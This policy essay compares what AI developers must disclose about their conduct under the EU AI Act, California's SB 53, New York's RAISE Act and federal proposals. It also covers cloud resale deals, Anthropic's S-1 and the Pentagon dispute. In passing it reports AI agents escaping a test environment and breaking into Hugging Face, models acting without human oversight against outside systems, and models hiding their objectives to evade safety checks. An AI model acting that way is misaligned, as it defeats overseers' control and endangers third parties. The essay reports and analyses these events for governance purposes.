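Formal rules can also change practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, reports that employees often use existing or expected regulation to win support for responsible AI work. A policy adopted for appearances may also help an employee argue for a budget. Decoupling is therefore a reason to ask for records of enforcement, but it can't by itself show that a particular company ignores its own rules.

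### Why seeing a system isn't enough

Even a complete description of a model might not give anyone much control over it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) criticises the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. For example, a researcher can download a model's open weights and study every parameter, but still can't make a company that uses the model fix its filters or reopen a wrongly suspended account.

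*Transparent to whom* argues that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience. That audience needs information it can use. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, note that benchmark results may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. They add that companies often report their programmes, when readers may find it more useful to know the real risks and who is responsible for them.

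This helps explain why the split persists. A 200-page system card meets a general demand for transparency and gives experts plenty to discuss. People who want to know how a company treats its users get little from it, but they are more scattered and have less influence. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid very low transparency scores but have little incentive to earn high ones. Publishing more about conduct wouldn't solve the whole problem, because annual ban figures won't change anything unless a customer, court or regulator can act on them.

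### When secrecy is justified

Companies have real reasons to withhold some information about deployment, but each reason applies only to certain details. They can often publish a total, or publish later, without causing the harm they want to prevent.

Privacy is the most obvious reason. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and removing names may not hide who they are. This rules out publishing transcripts without consent, but companies can publish counts from a large sample, with small groups merged so that nobody can pick out an individual. The harder problem is that people or software must examine private conversations to measure harm, and some customers have arranged for nobody to keep theirs. A company can respect those arrangements and publish a figure for the remaining conversations, as long as it says how much of its traffic the figure covers.

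Companies also have good reason to withhold details that would help offenders adapt. If a company published the exact pattern that triggers a ban, people would avoid it. But a spammer learns very little from the total number of accounts banned for spam, or from the share of bans overturned on appeal. Detection rates for each type of abuse are more sensitive because they show offenders where the defences are weak, so a company might reasonably withhold them until it has fixed the worst gaps. Companies can also describe individual cases once they have dealt with them. Allison-Hope and Wallace report that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covered a domestic surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Reports like this help governments and other developers recognise similar operations, but they can't show how common misuse is, because the company chooses the cases.

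The security argument is strongest for unpatched software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It reported the unpatched flaws through coordinated disclosure, which tells the software's maintainers first so they can fix them. Companies can address the security concern by publishing the details later, on a fixed timetable. Long delays are becoming harder to defend, because attackers can also use AI to search for flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that as searching becomes almost free, attackers will find a flaw whether or not anyone discloses it.

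Trade secrecy justifies hiding prices, customer lists and detailed usage figures, at least while they are current. Broad ranges published a year later would give competitors much less to work with. American companies already make similar partial disclosures when they redact sensitive terms from contracts they have to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Readers still know that the contract exists.

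Competition can also discourage companies from publishing safety information. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds evidence of a dangerous capability. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, but a rival may infer from it that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. The most advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so they withhold more. In a numerical example with invented values, advanced labs publish 18% of their dangerous findings and other labs publish 28%. The rival speeds up after 61% of the warnings.

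Ding then adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders but hides the warning from the rival. The rival now speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. The exact numbers mean little, but the example shows that private disclosure can protect people better than public disclosure alone. If the reward for public warnings is large enough in the same example, the rival speeds up after every warning and the risk of an accident rises.

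There is some evidence that rivals respond to news of progress. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is a reason to keep a model's capabilities secret, but companies already advertise those. A rival would learn almost nothing about a company's next model from a monthly count of suspended accounts.

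## What the law makes companies disclose

If companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their conduct, they may disclose it only when the law requires them to. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all impose disclosure duties on the developers of advanced models. All three laws start from the model, using the computing power that went into training it to determine which developers have the heaviest duties. They also require developers to disclose some information about their conduct, but most of it goes to officials in confidence.

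### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them for another year, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Article 53 contains the basic duties. A developer has to document how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. It has to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Only the summary has to be public, and most developers in the Transparency Index volunteered very little about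 their training data.

Article 55 adds duties for models that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and tell the AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

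Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a safety framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces severe risks. It also sends a model report, which explains how it applied the framework to a particular model and why it considers the release acceptable. The public gets only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers have two to 15 days to report serious incidents to the authorities, depending on the type of harm.

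Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher on transparency than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about downstream matters such as usage policies. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign, so the Code may not have caused the difference.

Some of the Act's other rules concern the product rather than the model. Since August 2026, companies that make chatbots have had to make sure users know they're talking to an AI system, and companies that publish deepfakes have had to label them. In Gao's example, a shop whose cameras use AI to read customers' emotions and pick advertisements for them has to put up a notice. The EU has postponed its stricter rules on high-risk uses until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that it already regulates. National authorities will do much of the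 enforcement of those rules, but by March 2026 only eight countries had told the Commission which office would be the point of contact.

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and make a company withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Anyone can complain to the office, and people who work with a developer can report violations in confidence. But the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will have to choose which companies' claims to check.

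### California's SB 53

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some kinds of harm. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that later bills focused on transparency partly because SB 1047 had been so controversial. One of them was SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

The statute, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA's archive of AI legislation, has two thresholds. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

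The legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report enough. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

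Developers must also publish a transparency report for every new frontier model, no later than the model's release. The report gives basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card that contains this information is enough. Companies had already adopted this kind of disclosure about their models, and SB 53 makes it a legal minimum.

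The transparency report covers little of what happens in deployment. A developer must list the restrictions on use that apply generally, but not the exceptions it negotiates with particular customers. It must also publish a report when it substantially modifies a model, but it decides what counts as substantial and explains the test in its own framework. A new system prompt or a weaker filter leaves the weights unchanged, so it probably wouldn't require a new report. Yet a system prompt alone made a large difference to safety in Anthropic's experiment.

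Other duties do cover how companies act. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

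However, the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve weapons such as biological ones, serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, or a model that evades control.
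- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm. If a chatbot's medical advice killed one patient, the death could count as a serious incident in the EU but probably not in California, because nobody had stolen the weights and the developer hadn't lost control of the model.

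The definition may also exclude some of the most alarming events of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. If nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, OpenAI probably had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived its monitoring in the way the law describes. The public has no right to find out whether OpenAI reported it, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor anonymised, combined figures every year.

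SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with directors every quarter. A protected employee could reveal conduct that the company's own reports left out. Someone who reviews accounts for fraud would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead, which SB 53 leaves in place.

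Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, whereas an EU fine could reach $300 million, or 3%.

A large developer can incur the penalty by not following its own framework, or by making a materially misleading statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This part of SB 53 most directly addresses the gap between policy and application, because the state can enforce a published promise. But a developer has a reason to write a vague framework that would be hard to break, and SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit of whether the developer followed it. The developer may also redact the published version, although it has to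 explain why and keep the original for five years, so investigators could still ask for it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after lawmakers agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

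The amended text, from the New York State Senate, drops the ban and repeats much of SB 53 word for word. It sets the same thresholds, requires the same framework and transparency report, and defines an incident the same way. It also requires confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and exempts those summaries and incident reports from public records requests.

New York has a stricter deadline for reporting an incident: 72 hours from when the developer concludes that one has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. Developers' frameworks must also describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires only a description of how they approach it. Penalties in New York are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. However, only California's law protects whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE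 Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

Large developers also have to register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, name their main owners and help pay for the office. The office can write rules and may consider requiring further reports or publications, including information about what happened after an incident. New York could then ask companies for more information about their conduct without passing another law. The office would need staff to use this information, and it made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

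### Which duties concern conduct

The table sorts the main duties under the three laws and the EU's voluntary Code.

| Where | Duty | Mainly about | Public or private |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Technical documentation | Model | Private, for the AI Office and companies that build on the model |
| EU | Summary of training data | Model | Public |
| EU | Copyright policy | Written policy | Publication is optional |
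| EU (Code) | Safety framework | Written policy | Private, with a public summary if necessary |
| EU (Code) | Model report | Model | Private, with a public summary if necessary |
| EU | Reports of serious incidents | Conduct | Private |
| EU | Telling people that they're dealing with AI | Conduct | Public |
| California, New York | Safety framework | Written policy | Public, with redactions |
| California, New York | Transparency report | Model | Public, with redactions |
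| California, New York | Summaries of risk from internal use | Conduct | Private |
| California, New York | Reports of critical safety incidents | Conduct | Private, with combined yearly figures |
| California | Channels and protection for whistleblowers | Conduct | Private, with combined yearly figures |
| New York | Registration and ownership | The company | Filed with the state, which publishes a list of registrants |

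These laws cover conduct as well as models. Of the 13 duties, five concern conduct and four concern the model, though dividing them differently would change the totals. The last column shows a clearer pattern, in which the public sees frameworks and descriptions of models while officials receive almost everything about conduct. The one exception is the notice that users are dealing with AI, which doesn't explain how a company monitors them or enforces its rules.

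The duties also cover only a small part of companies' conduct. The technical documentation required by the EU includes a model's usage policy and how the company distributes the model, but this documentation is private. None of the duties requires a developer to publish how many accounts it suspended, how many appeals succeeded or which customers got special terms. Other laws apply to some of this conduct. Consumer protection law covers misleading advertising, securities law can require listed companies to disclose important contracts, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms.

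Lawmakers have reasons to start with disclosure about models and frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right first step because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of agreement that companies should have to publish safety frameworks and follow them, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. These requirements are also easier to pass into law when the leading companies already meet many of them.

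California's legislature justified secrecy by finding that releasing incident reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Publishing the reports after a delay, as with software flaws, would address much of this concern. Instead, the laws give the public only anonymised totals, which can't show whether one developer has far more incidents than the others.

### Enforcement so far

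The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as September 1 and reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. Receiving a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

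The Hugging Face break-in had already raised doubts about how much the office would learn from companies. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the break-in from a company's blog post. At the time, in July, developers already had to report serious incidents, but the Commission couldn't yet fine them for failing to.

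California went further in late September, when Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in a formal investigation of the break-in (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also alleges deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

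Four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX a few days earlier to stop them from developing new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek its penalties, and the groups sued under an older law against unfair competition. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the July break-in, and that several companies later investigated thousands of other cases in which models had acted without human intervention. It says the targets included an Australian government health database and Georgia's vote counts.

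Both suits are less than a month old, and their claims are unproven. The claims are mostly about what the companies' own systems did during development and testing. If the parties in either case go on to exchange evidence, that could bring out monitoring records that SB 53 doesn't require anyone to publish.

New York can't enforce the RAISE Act before January, but it is already preparing to do so. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a team to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

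### Three proposals in Congress

Federal law could still displace these state laws, and by its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Congress hasn't passed a law regulating frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor as of September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Earlier in the year, federal proposals would have restricted the states. In July, Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argued that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. One of the draft's strengths was its broader definition of an incident, which, unlike those in the state laws, didn't require actual harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes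 this difference, but also that the definition left out models that deceive their developers.

That draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would have required model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. The Foundation for American Innovation says the bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, but generally let states regulate deployment and use. So the bill roughly separated the model from the company's conduct, and left most regulation of that conduct to the states.

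By December there were three main proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would rely on independent organisations to check developers and set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would control an important part of a company's conduct, the decision to release, but approval based on pre-release tests wouldn't by itself reveal how the company later monitored users or changed its filters.

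The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would go furthest in regulating what companies do. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The government could require specified levels of meaningful human oversight and limit how fast capabilities grow. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give them a financial reason to monitor their agents closely. The public might still not see what a company does, because the evaluators could learn a great deal without publishing it.

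Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The White House may move sooner. Its SI Force, they report, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors.

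## Distribution deals and who gets access

The laws on advanced AI leave most terms of supply to private contracts. These contracts matter because a model can reach people by several routes, and the route determines who can see how they use it, who can cut off their access and whose rules they must follow.

### Six routes to a user

The table shows the usual arrangement for each route, though individual contracts can differ.

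| Route | Who can see usage | Who can cut access off | Whose policy applies | Which terms are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or API | The developer, plus the customer's own company for business accounts | The developer | The developer's | Standard terms, but not negotiated ones |
| Resale through a cloud provider | Mainly the cloud provider | The cloud provider for one customer; the developer can withdraw the model | Both companies' | Standard terms, but little of the deal between the two companies |
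| Another firm's product | The firm, and often its supplier | The firm for one user; its supplier for the whole product | The firm's, within limits set by its suppliers | The product's terms, but not the supply contract |
| Government contract | The agency, and whoever else the contract allows | Depends on the contract | Whatever the two sides negotiate | Often very few |
| Early or restricted access | The developer, unless it agrees otherwise | The developer | The developer's, plus special conditions | The programme's outline, but seldom a full list of recipients |
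| Open weights | Whoever runs the model | Nobody, once someone has a copy | The developer's licence | The whole licence |

A developer has the most control when it sells directly, but it can bargain some of it away. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced automated monitoring that runs on customers' own clouds, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. By late November, business customers could keep their Fable and Mythos prompts and responses on their own servers, as Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

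Resale and embedding often go together. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives the example of the delivery company DoorDash, which used Amazon Bedrock to reach the models behind its voice assistant. The maker of the tenant's advice app is in the same position. But Snap built its My AI chatbot on OpenAI's own API, without a cloud reseller.

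Some people don't know they are dealing with a model. The FTC notes that online platforms may use generative AI behind the scenes to moderate content. If a model wrongly flags someone's post, that person can complain to the platform but has no account or contract with the developer, who may never learn of the mistake.

When a developer restricts access to a model, as with Mythos, it chooses who can use the model as well as the rules they must follow. That should make misuse easier to prevent, but outsiders usually can't see who was refused access, so they can't check whether the developer applies its criteria consistently.

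Anyone can read an open-weight model's licence, but the developer's main remedy for a breach is to sue the violators it learns about. But someone who uses the model through a cloud company can still lose access, because the company controls the account.

### What the FTC found with compulsory orders

Cloud companies and AI developers don't normally publish their contracts with each other, but the FTC has a legal power, known as section 6(b), to require companies to answer questions about their business. In January 2024, it used this power to order Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over information about three partnerships. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the FTC published its staff's findings in January 2025.

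According to press reports and company statements that the FTC collected, Microsoft had already invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

The cloud companies received shares in their partners or rights to part of the partners' profits. Press reports had also said the partners shared revenue, including from the developer's own API. Internal documents confirmed revenue sharing in more than one partnership, but the details are blacked out in the published report. If the press reports were right, a cloud company could earn money even from customers who bought directly from the developer.

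The developers promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services, which the FTC's staff call circular spending. Anthropic's publicly reported commitments were at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. The documents suggest that several of the companies saw the investments and the cloud contracts as linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that they were separate decisions by separate teams. One cloud company's internal list of reasons for its partnership began with the chance of a large cloud commitment.

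**Control.** At least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Some agreements also contained exclusivity or parity rights. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud at parity with those on its own API, so it couldn't release a new model there first or keep a much better version for its own customers.

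This parity requirement is a commercial term that could also affect safety. If a developer wanted to offer a risky new model only on its own platform for a month, because it can monitor use most closely there, that precaution could breach the contract. How much this matters depends on which safeguards still apply when the model is resold. Anthropic's real-time classifiers also cover traffic through Bedrock, so early resale may be less risky for it than for a developer that relies on reading logs.

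At least one cloud company could see how many customers used its AI partner's own API, and it viewed weekly revenue trends and updates on customers. More than one had rights to some of its partner's core technology, which can include models, training methods and source code. One planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. The partners could also place engineers inside each other's companies, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

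The cloud companies therefore already had some of the usage figures that researchers have asked developers to publish. In these partnerships, developers sometimes gave the figures to a competitor under contract while the public still lacked them, even though developers can reasonably worry about competitors having them.

The FTC's report also has large gaps. It combines or anonymises information to protect trade secrets, so readers often learn that "at least one" partnership had a certain term, but not which one. Redactions cut off several of its most specific sentences. The staff didn't attempt a formal legal or economic analysis or assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners dissented in part, according to the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

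The study was also about competition. Its main findings cover ownership, control, spending, shared resources and new products. None of these topics concerns which partner investigates abuse, or whether one must tell the other when it bans a customer. A regulator could use a compulsory order to obtain those terms just as easily.

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

To sell shares to the American public, a company has to file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue if the statement is misleading about something important, so the company has a strong reason to be thorough. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, notes that the SEC hasn't judged whether it is accurate or adequate. This version was preliminary, and Anthropic has since amended it.

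The filing names Anthropic's main partners and quantifies its obligations to them. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033, even if it doesn't use the computing capacity. The original filing put the minimum for Google at about $114.5 billion. An amended version raised that to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

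The three minimums now add up to about $276 billion, roughly 17 times Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). Zinner adds that Anthropic can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX's AI subsidiary could cost up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027.

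The same companies sell Anthropic's models. Cloud marketplaces produced 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic also describes its cloud partners as competitors.

*Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a report for a Chinese financial news site, relays the main figures on resale from a confidential draft of the filing that Reuters obtained in September. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar that Anthropic earned through their platforms in 2025, or roughly $351 million. At the end of that year, the two companies were also responsible for collecting 60% of the money that Anthropic's customers owed it. They could also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic warned that this could influence how much computing capacity they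 gave it and how hard they promoted its products.

Given these figures, the resale route is much more important than the system card suggests. If AWS doesn't pass on what its reviewers find, Anthropic could be missing signs of misuse across a large share of its business. The 48% is only a rough guide to how much activity takes place on other companies' systems, because it measures revenue rather than usage and Anthropic may itself serve some of the customers who buy through a marketplace.

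Dependence on valuable customers could also make it harder to enforce rules against them. McEachran notes in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. By 2026, no customer provided more than 10%. According to Zinner, Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing but can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones.

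A company in that position has a reason to keep big accounts open. But Anthropic says it has exceeded those revenue targets before. It also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could probably afford to lose a customer. These reports contain no evidence that it has been lenient with a big customer.

Amazon and Google have little formal say over Anthropic's decisions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes they would hold after the share sale, but those shares generally carry no votes. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders would have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the board. Any influence Amazon and Google have comes mostly from supplying computing power, bringing in customers and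 lending money.

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing describe threats to the business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. This warning is useful to anyone who relies on the test results in a system card.

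Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A system card can describe how likely a model is to help with an attack, but it doesn't usually explain whether victims could recover their losses.

Companies list risks partly because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence of how likely those risks are. The contracts are better evidence because they involve specific sums that other companies can check against their own accounts.

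Anthropic's and its partners' accounts of their deals don't always match. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 with filings its partners made in 2026. Of the 18 relationships it counted, only four appeared by name in both sides' documents. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, but the connection appeared by name only in Akamai's filings. Anthropic's and Amazon's valuations of the same loan notes also differed by $15.7 billion.

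Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, which only partly overlaps with what matters to users. Losing a customer worth 12% of revenue is important to both, but wrongly banning someone from a chatbot matters to that user and is unlikely to affect the share price. Most companies that train or deploy models don't sell shares to the public, so they don't have to file anything like an S-1.

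### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

One of the risks Anthropic described to investors was a dispute with a customer, the Pentagon, over its usage policy. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, because that could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Nolan reports. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk.

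Anthropic holds that a developer can set limits on what customers, including the government, do with its models. It challenged the designation in court and argued that the government was punishing it for its views. The government refused to accept any restrictions beyond the law and told the appeals court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

The government has a serious point about dependence, because an army can't easily plan around a tool that a private company might change or switch off during an operation. Voters can also remove a government that makes bad decisions about surveillance, but they have no such power over Anthropic. In Anthropic's favor, a lawful use can still be dangerous or abusive, especially where the law hasn't caught up with the technology. And the government doesn't ordinarily treat a supplier as a threat to national security for declining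 a contract.

Two courts have reached different results on parallel designations of Anthropic, which were made under different laws, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August 2026, a federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's security argument.

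On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither decision settles whether the government or the developer should have the final word on military uses, because the courts were reviewing what the government did to Anthropic after negotiations between the two failed.

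The security argument creates a problem for the rest of the industry. A developer can enforce a usage policy only if it can see how people use a model, adjust its safeguards or withdraw access. A government that treats those abilities as a danger has a reason to prefer models that the developer can't monitor, change or withdraw. It could use open weights, or run a closed model on its own machines under a contract that denies the developer access. In either case, the developer's published policy would be very hard to enforce.

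The public knows about these terms mainly because the two sides fell out. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's wording, its published usage policy could have stayed the same while a private contract allowed much more. Other developers may have agreed to such exceptions or refused them, and their published policies wouldn't necessarily show which.

The dispute may also change Anthropic's contracts with other customers. Anthropic warns in its filing that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. For instance, a bank that buys Claude through a cloud provider could ask for a guarantee that it can switch to another model at short notice.

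### Government access before release

The Pentagon dispute was about what a customer could do with a model. A few months later, the government also began to influence whether anyone could use certain models.

In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could access top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic returned them to the market on July 1.

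OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and concludes that the arrangement works as a licensing system in practice. The case for that description is fairly strong, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for almost three weeks will probably think hard before refusing a request, even if the framework is formally voluntary.

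Still, a licensing system normally has rules that companies can read in advance. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary written while the models were unavailable, makes a similar point by comparing the shutdown with a planned pause in AI development. A planned pause would apply before a release and follow a rule the company had already accepted. The June order took away models that people were already using, and the commentary attributes it to "an official's reading of the moment".

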